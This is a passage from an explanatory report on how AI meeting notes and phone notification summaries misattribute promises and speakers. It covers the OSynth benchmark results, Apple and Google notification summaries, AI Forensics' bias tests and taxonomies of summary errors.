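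The judge rated the final system 99.6% truthful on 1,200 conversations. This figure averages the answers about the customer's problem, promises and other actions by staff. Wu and colleagues publish no separate rate for false commitments. Human annotators gave lower ratings than the judge in a comparison that seems to cover an earlier version of the system. They rated its notes 91.7% truthful in English, 90.4% in Spanish and 87.5% in French, while the judge had given that version 99.5%. Notes that staff wrote themselves scored lower still, between 77.5% and 82.5%.

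The researchers also compared the judge with an expert's audit of 522 cases. On whether the notes included the promises, the judge had an accuracy of 96.5%, a precision of 38.9% and a recall of 58.3%. These figures are compatible only if a "positive" means a faulty summary and faulty summaries are rare. They are consistent with about 12 faulty summaries, of which the judge caught seven, and 11 sound summaries that it wrongly flagged. The human annotators had the same accuracy, but their precision and recall were lower, at 33.3% each. On overall truthfulness, the judge had a precision of 41.0% and a recall of 72.7%. A judge like this could help pick out notes for a person to check, but a truthfulness score of 99.6% from it does not show that false promises are almost absent.

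The task is probably harder in meetings than the Airbnb results suggest. Support cases resemble meetings in that they can involve several people and channels, and a false promise causes trouble for whoever reads the notes later. But the roles in a support case are much clearer. One side has a problem, the other offers to solve it, and the promises the system checks all come from staff. Tom, Lena and Marcus are colleagues, any of whom could take on the migration, suggest it or object to it. Support staff can also correct a note about their own promise as it appears, whereas Tom may not see his action item until Priya asks about it.

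Even the paper's sample notes can change the strength of a promise. A member of staff tells a guest, "i'll help you find the host," and the note records that he "offered to help", which weakens a commitment to an offer, though it matters little here. In Spanish, the difference can depend on a verb ending, as in "enviaré" ("I will send") and "enviaría" ("I would send"). Wu and colleagues cite such verb forms as one reason the Spanish notes gave a less complete record of what staff had done to solve a problem.

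### Ways to preserve the strength of a statement

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to keep hedges. In the clinical summaries, the guarded instruction raised the share of items at the right level by 12 to 19 percentage points. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) uses a similar prompt for group discussions, which asks for each piece of evidence with its conditions and qualifiers, along with any uncertainty and disagreement. But the prompt also sets a word limit, which leaves less room for the conditions.

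A status field would require the model to mark each item as an idea, a conditional offer, a commitment or one of the other statuses, and to state any condition, instead of writing only "migration, Tom, next week". The 78.4% result from Du and colleagues suggests that a model can often make this kind of choice correctly when asked directly. Gemini did best on clear denials and worst on "possible", so mistakes seem most likely between neighbouring statuses, such as an offer and a promise. The status also has to change when someone accepts or withdraws an offer, and it has to stay with the item. If the software exports Tom's offer to a task manager that records only open and finished tasks, the offer will again look like a promise.

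If a quotation were required, every action item would appear beside the words it came from. Priya could then see "I could look at the migration next week, if Lena's happy with that" next to "Tom will do the migration" and notice the difference. The quotation must be long enough to preserve the meaning. Du and colleagues asked for the shortest words that signalled the level of certainty, which would reduce Tom's remark to "could" and omit the condition. A decision made over several turns needs at least the proposal and the acceptance, because "OK sure sounds good" doesn't show what was accepted. Even a complete quotation can't show that Tom later withdrew his offer.

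A separate list of open proposals lets the software use a strict threshold for action items and still keep statements that fall below it, such as Tom's offer. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) also treats decisions and proposals as different kinds of key fact in a meeting. But if the list includes every passing idea, it will get too long and people will stop reading it. Limiting it to offers, unanswered requests and proposals that met an objection would keep the items most likely to need a reply.

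Asking the person named to confirm is the only one of these remedies that can settle the matter when the conversation was ambiguous. If the software asks Tom, "Did you agree to look at the migration next week?", his answer is itself a commitment or a refusal. Answering takes time and attention, so it makes sense to ask only about items that would assign someone a task. His silence shouldn't count as a yes, for the same reason that it didn't when Priya asked him for the figures.

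These remedies work better together, since each covers something the others miss. For Priya's call, the action-item list would be empty, and the list of open proposals would contain this:

Tom made a conditional offer, saying, "I could look at the migration next week, if Lena's happy with that." Lena objected because she would rather wait for legal.

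## Naming the right person for each action item

Even when someone has clearly taken on a task, software still has to work out who it was. If Lena says "I'll send the contract on Monday," she has made a firm promise, but the sentence doesn't contain her name, so the software has to get it from the speaker label. For other tasks, it has to identify the person from other clues, as these constructed examples show.

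| What people say | Main clue | Right assignee | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena: "I'll send the contract on Monday." | Speaker label | Lena | Marcus, if the label is wrong |
| Priya: "Tom, can you send me the figures?" Tom: "Sure." | Name spoken aloud | Tom | Priya, who described the task |
| Priya, talking about Lena: "She's promised to book the room." | Pronoun | Lena | Ana, if her name came up more recently |
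| Marcus: "The account manager has agreed to call the client." | Role | Whoever has that job | Marcus |
| Tom: "I'll take that one." The company has two Toms. | Invitation list | The Tom on the call | The other Tom |

Many tasks need several of these clues. *Action-Item-Driven Summarization of Long Meeting Transcripts* (2023) made an early attempt to combine them. Its system first picked out sentences containing tasks, such as "you need to do that before the next meeting". That sentence is useless on a list because it names neither the person nor the task, so the system used separate software to work out what the pronouns referred to. A language model can now do this while it extracts the tasks. *Speak for Me* (2026), which describes an AI delegate that attends meetings for someone, includes a prompt telling the model to replace "it" or "this approach" with the specific thing.

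An action item may also name people who aren't responsible for it. In one task from *OSynth*, the test of meeting software mentioned earlier, Simone Okafor has to check whether Karol moved a meeting and then tell Hwang how she will attend. A model that chose Karol or Hwang would assign the task to the wrong person.

### How the wrong person gets a task

Software can easily confuse the person who accepts a task with the person who requested it, because the request usually describes the task and the reply often doesn't. Priya's question mentions the figures and Tom's reply is only "Sure", so software that assigns a task to whoever described it would pick Priya. The prompt in *OSynth* leaves room for this mistake because its instruction for naming the responsible person is "use the speaker name if mentioned", and Priya and Tom are both speakers.

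AI summaries can also assign tasks to people who weren't at the meeting. A Zoom customer posting as roasterboy complained in *AI Companion and hallucinations* (2025) that Zoom's assistant had done this. A Zoom employee replied that a remark such as "Bob Smith needs to approve XYZ" could make Bob the assignee. That could well happen, and it would be wrong, because Bob hasn't agreed to anything and the actual task is to ask him. But it doesn't explain this complaint, because roasterboy hadn't found the person's name in the attendee list or the transcript.

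Another customer's post, *Someone else's meeting summary included with mt meeting summary* (2025), describes a summary that was correct except that its next steps included tasks for strangers, on subjects nobody had discussed. Neither report has been independently confirmed. If the second is accurate, the next steps included material from another meeting, which is a worse error than assigning a task to the wrong colleague.

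Similar names cause a different problem. One of the invented companies in *OSynth* employs both Devon Ashby and Devansh Pillai, so "Dev can take it" could mean either. Software can't require an exact match, because colleagues use nicknames. People at the same company call Dillon Hargrove "Dill", which an exact match would miss.

Commitments that use "we" are even harder to assign. If Marcus tells a client, "We'll get you the figures by Friday," he may mean himself, his team or the whole company. A task list that allows only one name per item will probably show Marcus, because the transcript labels him as the speaker, even if all his colleagues know that Tom has the figures.

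A more capable model may get better at identifying the right speaker and still invent action items. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) used software to search for questions that AI meeting assistants answer badly. Of the failures it found, 16.0% attributed something to the wrong speaker, but this share of failures doesn't show how often an assistant names the wrong person. The error was more common in weaker models. The distinctive failure of GPT-5.2-chat, the strongest of the three models tested, was fabricating action items.

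A wrong name also affects who sees the task. Webex's *Schedule a meeting from an action item* explains that the app highlights your name beside tasks assigned to you. If the task is to schedule a meeting, you can click it and the assistant will suggest a time and invitees. If Lena promised to arrange a call but the list names Marcus, he gets the highlighted task and the link, and nothing draws Lena's attention to her promise.

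### How OSynth measures assignees

To check whether a summary assigns tasks to the right people, researchers need to know who took on each task in the meeting. Real recordings rarely come with that information, and some collections replace people's names to protect their privacy. For *OSynth*, researchers at Otter.ai, which sells a notetaker, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent 160 organisations, each with staff, projects, past decisions and outstanding tasks. They used this background to generate meetings, emails, documents and slides, then had speech software read the meetings aloud in cloned voices. This produced 570 hours of audio with known speakers and assignees.

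They tested two systems on 238 meetings from 15 of the organisations. One used OpenAI models, with GPT-5.5 writing the summaries and task lists. The other used Google's Gemini models, with Gemini 3 Flash doing that job. Each system processed every meeting three times:

- with only the audio;
- with its own transcripts, summaries and task lists from earlier meetings as well;
- with full context, which added voice samples, a list of names, emails and slides.

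The table gives two scores, both from 0 to 1. Assignee accuracy measures whether a system named the right person for each task it listed. Name consistency measures how often the system gave a speaker the same name from one meeting to the next.

| System and measure | Audio only | With its earlier outputs | Full context |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI, assignee accuracy | 0.485 | 0.504 | 0.690 |
| Gemini, assignee accuracy | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.630 |
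| OpenAI, name consistency | 0.220 | 0.219 | 0.476 |
| Gemini, name consistency | 0.265 | 0.254 | 0.349 |

Full context helped both systems a great deal, mostly by helping them get names right, since their ordinary word error rates hardly changed (from 16.2% to 14.4% for OpenAI and from 9.9% to 9.5% for Gemini). Earlier outputs alone made almost no difference, probably because they contain the system's own mistakes, including names it invented.

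### Why the accuracy scores don't rank the systems

The researchers required Gemini to match an assignee's full name exactly, but OpenAI's system could earn partial credit for matching part of it. If Devon Ashby took on a task and both systems wrote "Devon", only OpenAI's would get any credit. Gemini may therefore have been at least as good as OpenAI's system at choosing the right person, despite its lower scores.

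Exact matching probably also exaggerates how much context helped Gemini. Colleagues seldom use surnames in meetings, so a system with only the audio would often be unable to produce "Devon Ashby". The name list supplies the surname. Part of the rise from 0.069 to 0.630 may therefore come from adding surnames to first names that were already correct, but the published scores don't show how much.

Gemini's score of 0.069 combines several kinds of error, so it doesn't mean that Gemini gave 93% of tasks to the wrong colleague. Some tasks went to real people who never took them, but others went to invented names or were labeled "Unassigned" or "Speaker 2", which doesn't attribute a promise to any named person.

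### Bevan, Devin and Devon Ashby

A one-to-one call between Devon Ashby and his manager about a payment system shows what changed between the three tests. One of Ashby's tasks was to document whether the system could charge a customer twice when a failed payment was retried.

OpenAI's system assigned the task to "Bevan" when given only the audio, and to "Devin" when given its earlier outputs. No one at the company has either name. It wrote the correct name, "Devon Ashby", only when given full context. The same thing happened with six very similar tasks from the call, so full context raised the meeting's assignee accuracy from 0 to 1.

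The audio-only system also changed people's names between meetings. In a call two days later, it labelled Devon "Devin" instead of "Bevan". Anyone searching its notes for Devon's tasks would find some under each wrong name and none under his own. With full context, he was labelled Devon Ashby both times. That was better than usual, since OpenAI's system scored only 0.476 for name consistency even with full context. For a manager checking what Devon has promised over a month, consistent naming may matter as much as accuracy within one meeting.

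In a more worrying example from a different company, Darren had to deliver a design document by Friday, but the audio-only system assigned the job to "Ryan", and nobody in the meeting had that name. It also garbled the product's name, so a colleague reading the list would have had trouble recognising the task from its description. Using full context corrected both errors.

### Voice samples and workplace text

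The researchers also tested which context helped, using OpenAI's system and an earlier set of 50 meetings. Assignee accuracy was 0.524 when the system had only its earlier outputs. It rose to 0.698 with voice samples added, to 0.752 with workplace text (the name list, emails, slides and agendas) added instead, and to 0.792 with both.

Text and voice samples each helped a lot alone, but voice samples added only 0.04 once the system had the text. With 50 meetings and no published margin of error, a difference that small could be chance, so *OSynth* seems to overstate the result when it calls this the clearest case of the two kinds of context complementing each other. The test also added all the text at once, so it can't show whether a staff list alone would have been enough. A company might want to know, since handing over a staff list is a much smaller step than opening everyone's email.

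Context can help a system name the right person even when the transcript is very inaccurate. One test covered 27 meetings from one organisation, using a system built from open speech software, with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the task lists. Full context raised the system's assignee accuracy from 0.012 to 0.465, although its word error rate worsened from 55.9% to 63.8%. A reader would then see the right name beside many of the tasks but might struggle to understand the tasks themselves.

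### How far the results carry over to real meetings

The main weakness of *OSynth* is its synthetic speech. The researchers made a short voice sample for each person and based every line that person spoke on it, so matching a voice to its sample was probably easier than it would be with real colleagues. The emails and documents also had no typing errors. *OSynth* does not claim that its scores would be the same on natural recordings.

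The scripts are fairly convincing. People who work in meeting transcription read pairs of short excerpts, one real and one synthetic, and identified the synthetic one 56.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they were reading text, so this result is little evidence of whether the voices were realistic.

The researchers also tested eight real meetings from the AMI collection. With more context, the faithfulness score of Gemini's summaries rose from 3.50 to 3.63 out of 5. This doesn't support the assignee results, because the LLM judge had instructions to ignore who said what. The extra context was also much more limited. It consisted of the system's earlier outputs and the meeting title, with no voice samples.

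Otter.ai also has a commercial interest in showing that notetakers work better with access to more of a company's information. It is still believable that access helps, since a system can hardly write "Devon Ashby" without access to his surname. How much it helps in a real office is much less certain.

### When context supplies the wrong colleague

More context also gives software more real people to mix up. "Bevan" looks odd to anyone who knows the team, but if the list had said "Devansh Pillai", a reader could easily have believed it, and Devansh might have started on the work.

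In an example from *OSynth*, OpenAI's system attributed a remark to "Unknown speaker" when it had only the audio. With full context, it attributed the remark to Darren Okafor, but Yuki had made it. *OSynth* includes the passage to show that context corrected some technical terms, and it doesn't comment on the wrong name. This single example shows that context can lead a system to replace an unknown speaker with the wrong colleague, but not how often that happens.

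The instructions for matching voices may contribute to such errors, because they give the model the voice samples and tell it to choose exactly one of the names, with no option for "none of these". If a client without a voice sample joined a call, a system that followed these instructions would have to label her with an employee's name, and any promise she made could then end up on that employee's list. OpenAI's own guide for developers, *Build a Speaker-Aware Meeting Intelligence Pipeline with Audio Diarization* (2026), describes a safer approach in which voices that match no sample keep a generic label such as "speaker_0". The pipeline accepts samples for at most four people, so larger meetings will often have some generic labels.

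Emails could also mislead the model. If last month's emails describe Marcus as responsible for the migration, a model might assign him a migration task that Tom accepted on today's call. *OSynth* doesn't report whether this happened, but one sensible precaution would be to let the model use outside information to complete a name from the meeting, such as turning "Tom" into his full name, but not to replace him with someone else.

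*ContextFact* (2026) applies a similar rule to the long-term memory of AI assistants, instructing the model to create a new entry when it can't reliably match something new to one existing entry. The rule covers things such as projects and events, not the speakers themselves, but it would suit assignees too. If "Dev" could be Devon or Devansh, the list could keep "Dev" with a note that it is unclear who that is.

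### When "unassigned" is the better answer

A missing name usually does less harm than a wrong one. If the figures are due on Friday and nobody is listed beside them, Priya can ask who is preparing them. If Marcus is listed by mistake instead of Tom, she has no reason to ask, Marcus may miss or ignore the task, and Tom may assume that Marcus has taken over.

The software should leave a task unassigned when the group has agreed to do something but nobody has said who will do it, or when two people fit the description equally well. A sentence that lacks a name can still be clear. If Lena is clearly identified as the person who said "I'll send it," the software should assign the task to her. Otherwise the list would be full of blanks that someone has to fill in by hand.

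OpenAI's guide makes the owner of a task optional and instructs the model not to invent names and to leave unknown owners empty. Every task must also cite a passage of the transcript and quote from it, and software checks that the quotation is there. That check wouldn't catch every wrong owner. A task assigned to Priya could quote Tom saying "I'll send them" and pass, because the quotation is genuine.

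Accuracy scores can favor systems that guess names over systems that leave them blank. Suppose two systems each list ten tasks, all with a known assignee. The first names seven people correctly and three wrongly, while the second names six correctly and leaves four blank. Their accuracy is 70% and 60%, but only the first attributes promises to three people who didn't make them. *OSynth*'s measure presumably scores a blank no higher than a wrong name, so a developer who tuned a notetaker to raise that score would have an incentive to make it guess.

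The label "Unassigned" is more useful with an explanation. For the promise to the client, the entry could read, "Send the figures by Friday. Unassigned: Marcus said 'we'll get you the figures' but did not say who would send them."

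## Shortening messages and email into notifications

A notification summary has only a line or two on a lock screen, so it lacks the room a task list has to explain why an item has no owner. Priya may read it while walking to her next meeting. The software often has very little text to work from.

### From several messages to one line

When notifications build up on an iPhone, Apple's software summarises the ones the user has missed from an app, as Kowatek's *Apple Intelligence notification summaries are honestly pretty bad* explains. A small icon marks the summary, and tapping it opens the original notifications. Apple says the iPad version summarises "long or stacked notifications", so a single long message can get a summary too.

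App developers can influence which messages the phone summarises together by attaching a thread identifier to each notification, according to Courier, which sells software for sending notifications. In Courier's example, seven messages from one conversation become a single sentence. If developers don't group notifications deliberately, the phone may combine unrelated ones.

The model that writes these summaries runs on the phone, so it has to be small enough for the phone's memory and battery. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024) describes one with about 3 billion parameters, which Apple trained further for tasks such as summarising notifications. Google's Pixel phones also process the text on the device, according to Android Central's *How to set up and use Android AI notification summaries*. This avoids sending private messages to a server.

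A bigger model would still lack context. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* points out that Apple's software shortens an already short notification without opening the app or following a link. In a conversation, it may therefore have none of the messages the user has already read. Suppose Priya asks Tom, "Has legal approved the migration?" and he later replies, "Not yet, but Lena has." If the model receives only his reply, it has to guess what Lena has done.

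### How one line can change who did what

The following examples are made up. The second column gives the name that the phone displays above the summary.

| What arrives | Name displayed | False summary |
|---|---|---|
| Tom writes, "Ana's resigned. Can we talk?" | Tom | "Resigned; wants to talk." |
| Ana writes, "I can't make Thursday," Tom writes, "The client's still coming," and Lena writes, "Shall we move it?" | Demo team | "Client can't make Thursday; demo moved." |
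| Marcus writes, "If this build fails again I'm moving to a farm." | Marcus | "Build failed; moving to a farm." |
| Lena writes, "The client wrote 'your team ignored us'. Any idea why?" | Lena | "Team ignored client; asks why." |

The first summary is misleading because it leaves out Ana's name. People often drop the subject of a sentence in short notes, and readers fill it in from the context. Tom's name is at the top of the notification, so Priya thinks that Tom has resigned.

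The second summary wrongly reports the client as absent instead of Ana and turns Lena's question into a decision. An accurate version would be "Ana can't make Thursday; client still coming; Lena asks about moving it." As with Priya's call, this version is no shorter than the messages.

Marcus's joke becomes a plan, and the condition he put on it disappears. In the last example, the client accused the team, but the notification shows the accusation under Lena's name without quotation marks. Priya could easily think that Lena is criticising her colleagues.

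A notification normally displays the sender's own words, so people may mistake a summary shown there for a quotation. A meeting summary, by contrast, looks like someone's account of the meeting. If a lock screen shows "Resigned; wants to talk" under Tom's name, the icon may be the only sign that Tom didn't write those words.

### Errors in personal messages and email

*Notification Summary Miscues* (2025), a post on the blog One Foot Tsunami, collects errors that its author noticed within a few days. One email confirmed an order for $4.27, and the summary gave the price as $427. The summary of a receipt for two electric bike rides added three numbers instead of two, as if the author had taken a third ride. Both errors concern money, but the second resembles merged context because the summary seems to treat separate figures from the receipt as the same kind.

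Apple's software has also misreported personal news. TrendWatching's *Apple’s AI summaries* describes how it misunderstood a mother's message to her son about a challenging hike. heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* uses a summary that the son posted as an example of the problem.

A press release in MarTech Series reports more systematic tests of Apple's email summaries. Changing or removing an email's first line altered the summary in fewer than half the tests. When the testers used a famous text such as the Gettysburg Address, the model sometimes drew on its training data instead of the email. Identical messages sometimes produced different summaries at different times or on different devices. If that happens with ordinary mail, two people could see different summaries of the same email, and someone who reports a false summary may be unable to reproduce it.

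### AI Forensics' tests of Apple's model

*On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), by the nonprofit AI Forensics, reports tests of whether Apple's model tends to repeat the same kind of mistake, which collections of amusing mistakes can't show. The researchers wrote an application that sent texts to the model through Apple's tools for outside developers.

The largest test used more than 70,000 scenarios, each featuring two people with different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. A constructed example is "The surgeon called the nurse because she was running late." The summary "Nurse was running late" would be unfaithful because the original leaves open who was late.

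Apple's model connected the pronoun to one profession in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices (about 52% of all summaries) followed gender stereotypes. If the scenarios were evenly balanced, random guessing would have followed the stereotype in about half of the choices. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* reports that the model's choices also closely matched the actual share of women in US professions. This is another form of circumstantial inference, like GPT-4's conclusion that Johnny was Greg and Betsy's son. Most nurses are women, which makes one reading more likely but doesn't show who was late.

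A second test used 900 ambiguous scenarios about characteristics such as age, disability, nationality, religion and sexual orientation. In one scenario, one of two clients had tested positive, but the text did not specify which. The model attributed the positive result to the gay client. In another, one of two panellists was unfamiliar with a topic, and the summary identified the panellist with short stature as the unfamiliar one.

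Apple's model invented an association of this kind 15% of the time, and 72% of these followed a stereotype. Gemma3-1B, a Google model about a third of the size, did so 6% of the time, and 59% of these followed a stereotype. Stereotyped associations were therefore invented in about 11% of Apple's summaries and 3.5% of Gemma's. This is good evidence that a small model needn't make these errors as often as Apple's did. Gemma's summaries may not have been better overall, though, because a summary that mentions neither client can't link the wrong one to a test result.

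AI Forensics also tested which details a summary keeps. The researchers wrote 200 news stories, made four versions of each with a protagonist of a different ethnicity, and summarised every version ten times, for 8,000 summaries. The summaries mentioned the protagonist's ethnicity in 53% of cases when the protagonist was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. With 200 real BBC headlines, the model kept women's first names in 80% of summaries and men's in 69%. These results show that a person's ethnicity or gender can affect which details a summary keeps, though they don't concern who did what.

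The number of summaries in the other tests is less clear. AppleInsider and The Decoder both report more than 10,000 for the whole study, but testing 70,000 scenarios once each would produce 70,000 summaries. The published percentages also don't show whether the researchers summarized each of the 900 social scenarios repeatedly, as they did the news stories. Repetition would matter because ten summaries of the same text are less informative than summaries of ten different texts.

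The study's main limitation is that AI Forensics made the texts ambiguous on purpose, so the 77% does not measure how often notifications on people's phones name the wrong person. AI Forensics acknowledges that the scenarios were synthetic and that real messages may be worded differently, and AppleInsider considers the ambiguous pronouns the study's biggest flaw. Colleagues mostly use names, which leaves less ambiguity for the model to resolve.

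Still, a message that Priya understands can be ambiguous without the rest of the conversation. If she and Marcus have been discussing Ana all morning, "she might cancel" needs no explanation. A model that receives only his latest messages, one of which mentions Lena, may have to choose between Ana and Lena. Notification software may therefore encounter ambiguity more often than the people exchanging messages do, though AI Forensics' results can't show how much more often.

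The testers also accessed the model through the developer tools rather than through phone notifications. AppleInsider argues that this closely matches what users of third-party messaging apps might experience. But Apple trained its models specifically for notification summaries, so the results could differ if the model in the developer tools lacked that training or received different instructions.

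### A false headline under the BBC's name

The best-known error occurred in December 2024, when an Apple notification summary of BBC news included "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, whom police had arrested over the killing of insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. The BBC complained because the false statement looked like its own reporting.

*BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* (Willison, 2024) describes another summary, which reduced a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu to "Netanyahu arrested". The summary named the right man but reported the warrant as an arrest. The summary of Priya's call made the same kind of error when it changed "might cancel" to "is cancelling".

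Willison argues that it is irresponsible to leave headline summaries to a language model without human review. A publisher could employ someone to check each summary before readers see it. With a private message, usually only the recipient can check the summary, and they have not yet read the original.

Apple first replied that the summaries were optional and the originals easy to open, according to Android Authority. It also promised clearer labels. It then suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps but kept them for messages. AI Forensics found the same distortions in message summaries, The Decoder reports.

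News summaries returned in iOS 26, the 2025 version of the iPhone's software, although the BBC had asked Apple not to bring them back. In test versions, users could turn summaries on or off separately for news and entertainment, for communication and social media, and for all other apps. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* quotes Andrew Cunningham of the technology site Ars Technica, who describes a large red warning to people enabling the news category that "summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines."

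The new version could still be confusing. In an example from Heise online, it shortened five news items to "Cannabis smells everywhere; Ozzy Osbourne's influence on heavy metal; smell and age intelligence". Each fragment had some basis in the news, but together they made little sense.

### What Apple and Google offer in late 2026

Apple released major software updates on 14 September 2026 (Apple, *Archive*, 2026). *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that many of the new features in iOS 27, the current iPhone software, use a newer generation of Apple's AI models. The AI Forensics study came out seven months before these updates, so its percentages may no longer apply.

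Apple developed the new models with Google. One still has 3 billion parameters. Another, for Apple's most capable devices, has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time. In Apple's own comparison on general text tasks, human graders preferred the new small model's answer in 45.6% of cases and its predecessor's in 23.3%. Apple's announcement gives no results for notification summaries. A grader may prefer an answer for its style or completeness, so these figures can't show whether the new model would still leave Ana's name out of Tom's message.

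Google took a narrower approach when it introduced summaries for the Pixel 9 and 10 in November 2025. They covered only long English conversations in messaging apps such as Google Messages and WhatsApp, according to 9to5Google's *How AI Notification Summaries work on the Pixel 9 and 10* (2025). The software skipped short messages, messages that mixed languages and those containing only emoji. It also supported Google Chat, which many organisations use for work.

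The summaries appear in italics with a sparkle icon. Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications* explains that users can expand or tap them to see the full thread. Roth reports in *Google android 16 update ai notification summaries* that other phone makers, such as Samsung, can add the feature to their Android phones.

The defaults differ too. Google left the feature off until the user enabled it. According to iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone*, turning on Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, also turned on notification summaries for all apps except news and entertainment apps, for which summaries were suspended. Someone who has never looked at the settings is therefore more likely to receive summaries on an iPhone with Apple Intelligence enabled than on a Pixel.

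### Labels, settings and messages to leave alone

A label helps Priya realise that Tom may not have written the words under his name, but it doesn't help her see that Ana is the one who resigned. Android also warns users that summaries "may contain errors", Android Authority reports, but the warning applies equally to accurate and false summaries. Cunningham describes Apple's red warning only for news and entertainment, so it may not cover messages about colleagues, where a false summary can matter just as much to the person who receives it.

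Letting people choose summaries app by app gives them more control. Priya could allow them for a busy social app and turn them off for work chat. But if her company uses one app for everything, she can't get summaries of a noisy group chat about lunch without also getting them for direct messages about resignations. If the feature is off by default, at least only people who chose summaries will receive them.

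The most useful safeguard against a wrong name is access to the original text, which Priya can open with one tap to correct the mistake. This safeguard works well for an alarming line such as "Resigned; wants to talk", because she would open it. "Client can't make Thursday; demo moved" is more dangerous because it looks routine, so she might change her calendar without reading the messages.

Checking every line of a summary against the original would catch errors, but it would also remove the reason for having summaries. In TechRadar's *I’ve disabled this iOS 26 Apple Intelligence feature*, a reviewer describes reading the summaries and then the originals anyway because the summaries weren't reliable enough. This took longer than reading the originals alone, so the reviewer mostly kept the feature off.

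Google sensibly excludes short messages from summaries because they already fit on the screen and shortening them saves little time. Tom's five words about Ana would presumably appear as he wrote them.

The case for summarising group chats is weaker than the case for summarising long messages from one person. According to Android Authority, Google limits the feature to longer messages and group conversations partly to give the model more context. A long message from one person provides that context, but a group conversation also adds people whom the model can confuse. The false line about Thursday's demo came from a group of only three.

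Phones could also avoid summarising sensitive subjects such as illness, money or resignations, but the software would first have to recognise the subject. A model that interprets a joke about a farm literally may not recognise bad news delivered as a joke. Rules based on visible features would be easier to apply. The phone could display the original whenever a message contains quoted or forwarded text, and summarise long messages only when they all come from one person. For the demo team's chat, it could show "3 messages from Ana, Tom and Lena".

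## Classifying and measuring errors about who said or promised what

AI Forensics wrote its test messages to provoke particular errors, which made those errors fairly easy to count. An ordinary meeting summary can go wrong in several ways within one sentence, so counting its errors requires sorting them into types first. Researchers have published several lists of types, which classify some of the mistakes in Priya's summaries differently.

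### Where Priya's summaries fit

*CONFIT* (Tang, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives an early list of error types. Its "wrong reference" type covers summaries that name one person in place of another, as when "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" becomes "Darlene asked Mohit about the test." A separate type, "modality", covers changes to words such as "may" and "could".

*TOFUEVAL* (Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues, 2024) calls it "misreferencing" when a summary attaches a real event or property to the wrong person or thing. It groups tense and modality errors into one type and adds another for opinions that a summary states as fact.

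*What's under the hood* (Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues, 2024) collects error types for meeting summaries from earlier research. One type, "wrong references", includes cases where the summary credits a statement, opinion or action to the wrong participant or leaves the participant out.

Ramnath and colleagues published the newest list of error types, DIAL-SUMMER, in February 2026. It separates speaker misattribution from wrong linking, such as saying a Netflix programme is on Peacock. It uses "viewpoint distortion" for presenting a speaker's words as fact, and "changed meaning" for exaggeration and other alterations to what people said.

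The table applies these definitions to the constructed example. The fourth row is the version of the call summary that does not name Marcus as the source of the news.

| False or incomplete wording | CONFIT | TofuEval | Meeting error types | DIAL-SUMMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tom will do the migration" (he offered to look at it) | Modality | Tense or modality | Incorrect reasoning or hallucination | Changed meaning |
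| "with Lena's agreement" (she wanted to wait) | No clear type | Contradiction or reasoning error | Incorrect reasoning or hallucination | Changed meaning or wrong linking |
| "Marcus is cancelling the demo" (he said Ana might) | Wrong reference and modality | Misreferencing and modality | Wrong reference | Speaker misattribution or wrong linking, and changed meaning |
| "Ana might cancel the demo" (Marcus reported this) | Missing information | No clear type | Wrong reference | Viewpoint distortion |
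| "Tom cancelled Thursday's demo" (Ana did) | Wrong reference | Misreferencing | Wrong reference | Speaker misattribution |

Only the last row is easy to classify. The agreement falsely attributed to Lena is hard to classify because the summary took her name from Tom's remark and reversed her position. CONFIT has a type for negation errors, but it covers a missing or misplaced "not", and Lena never used the word.

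The line about Marcus is hard to classify for a different reason. DIAL-SUMMER defines speaker misattribution as swapping or misreferencing the speakers, and Ana wasn't on the call. One annotator could reasonably choose that type because Marcus was a speaker, and another could choose wrong linking because the summary attached Ana's possible cancellation to him. TofuEval's "opinion as fact" comes close to fitting the fourth row, but Marcus was passing on news, not giving an opinion.

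The meeting error types have no separate category for a lost hedge, so a count based on them would group Tom's invented promise with a wrong date or an unsupported conclusion. Circumstantial inferences are also hard to classify. DIAL-SUMMER could treat "their son" as added context, while TofuEval doesn't count everyday common-sense knowledge as an error.

Two studies can therefore report different misattribution rates for the same summaries, so readers can't simply compare or average their figures. All four lists also treat the written dialogue, or a human summary of it, as correct. If diarization puts Lena's remark under Marcus's name, the summary line "Marcus would rather wait for legal" matches the transcript and counts as faithful.

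### What people found when they checked summaries

For CONFIT, Tang and colleagues examined four models' summaries of 19 short chats from SAMSum, 76 summaries in total. Two of the models were versions of BART. Missing information and wrong references together made up about 45% of the errors. Because this figure is a share of errors rather than of summaries, and includes omissions, it doesn't show how many summaries named the wrong person.

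Their definitions compare each summary with one written by a person, which can hide mistakes. In a chat they reproduce, Amanda says she has just texted Larry. In the model's summary she "will text Larry", and in the human summary she "needs to contact Larry". Both treat a text she has already sent as something she still has to do, so comparing them would reveal little.

Tang and colleagues then trained models to distinguish correct human summaries from altered ones, including versions with the nouns swapped. They also trained them to identify whether two words came from the same speaker, to help them work out who "I" referred to. They report fewer errors of every kind in summaries of chats and meetings. This second task directly addressed a cause of misattribution, but the models are now several generations old.

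TofuEval used longer conversations with more people. It contains 50 interviews from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN and 50 city council meetings. The conversations are 800 to 1,200 words long and have about five speakers on average. The researchers asked five models to summarise three topics per conversation in fewer than 50 words each, but most models wrote longer summaries on average. Professional linguistic annotators then judged whether the conversation supported each summary sentence.

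GPT-3.5-Turbo, the strongest of the five models, made at least one factual error in 22.2% of its interview summaries and 10.9% of its council summaries when the topic was central to the conversation. The averages across all five models were 37.2% and 30.4%. These figures cover every type of error, so the rate of misreferencing must have been lower.

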